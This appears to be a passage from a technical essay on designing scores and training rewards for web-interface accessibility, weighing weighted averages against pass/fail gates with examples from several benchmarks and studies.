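In a weighted average, a high score in one area offsets a low score in another. With the equal average above, raising appearance from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.10, whereas enlarging the icon buttons adds about 0.06. *WebUIProof* also sums its parts: a bonus for code, a vision score, the success rate of an agent that operates the page, and a penalty. A page that fails the agent's tests can still gain points for its appearance. The agent fills in forms and clicks, so it might well sign up through the "Create account" div without difficulty.

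The ranking also depends on which measures are averaged. In the study by Huq and colleagues, the general instructions score higher than no instructions on accessibility alone, at 92.13 to 88.06. If function and accessibility each count for half, the general instructions fall to 85.28, below the 92.75 for no instructions, and the contrast instructions rank first with 93.42.

A gate prevents this kind of trade, because a page that fails it gets none of the credit that depends on passing. But a strict gate can make the score useless for ranking. All 90 websites failed on contrast, so a rule that gave zero for any contrast violation would have given them all the same score.

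Training has the same problem. A11yn's method learns from differences between versions of a page, so it has nothing to learn from when all six versions get zero. The first reward in *When Interfaces Speak* gave zero to every interface that failed a basic check. The revised one gives 0.02 if the code has the wrong format, 0.05 if it is incomplete and 0.10 if it doesn't render, so a model can still learn from differences between failed interfaces. The partial credit within each stage of the sign-up design has the same effect.

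Gates also make test errors matter more. Axe-core once mistook a dark background for white and flagged a readable link. A mistake like that lowers an average score only slightly, but at a gate it can cancel the credit for everything that follows. Only tests with very few false reports should serve as gates, and a person should be able to overrule them.

Choosing the order of the gates means judging whose barriers come first. In the design for the sign-up page, darker helper text helps a mouse user with low vision a great deal, but it gets no credit until the keyboard run succeeds. A benchmark can report the result of each stage separately so that readers can apply their own order, but a training run needs one order fixed in advance.
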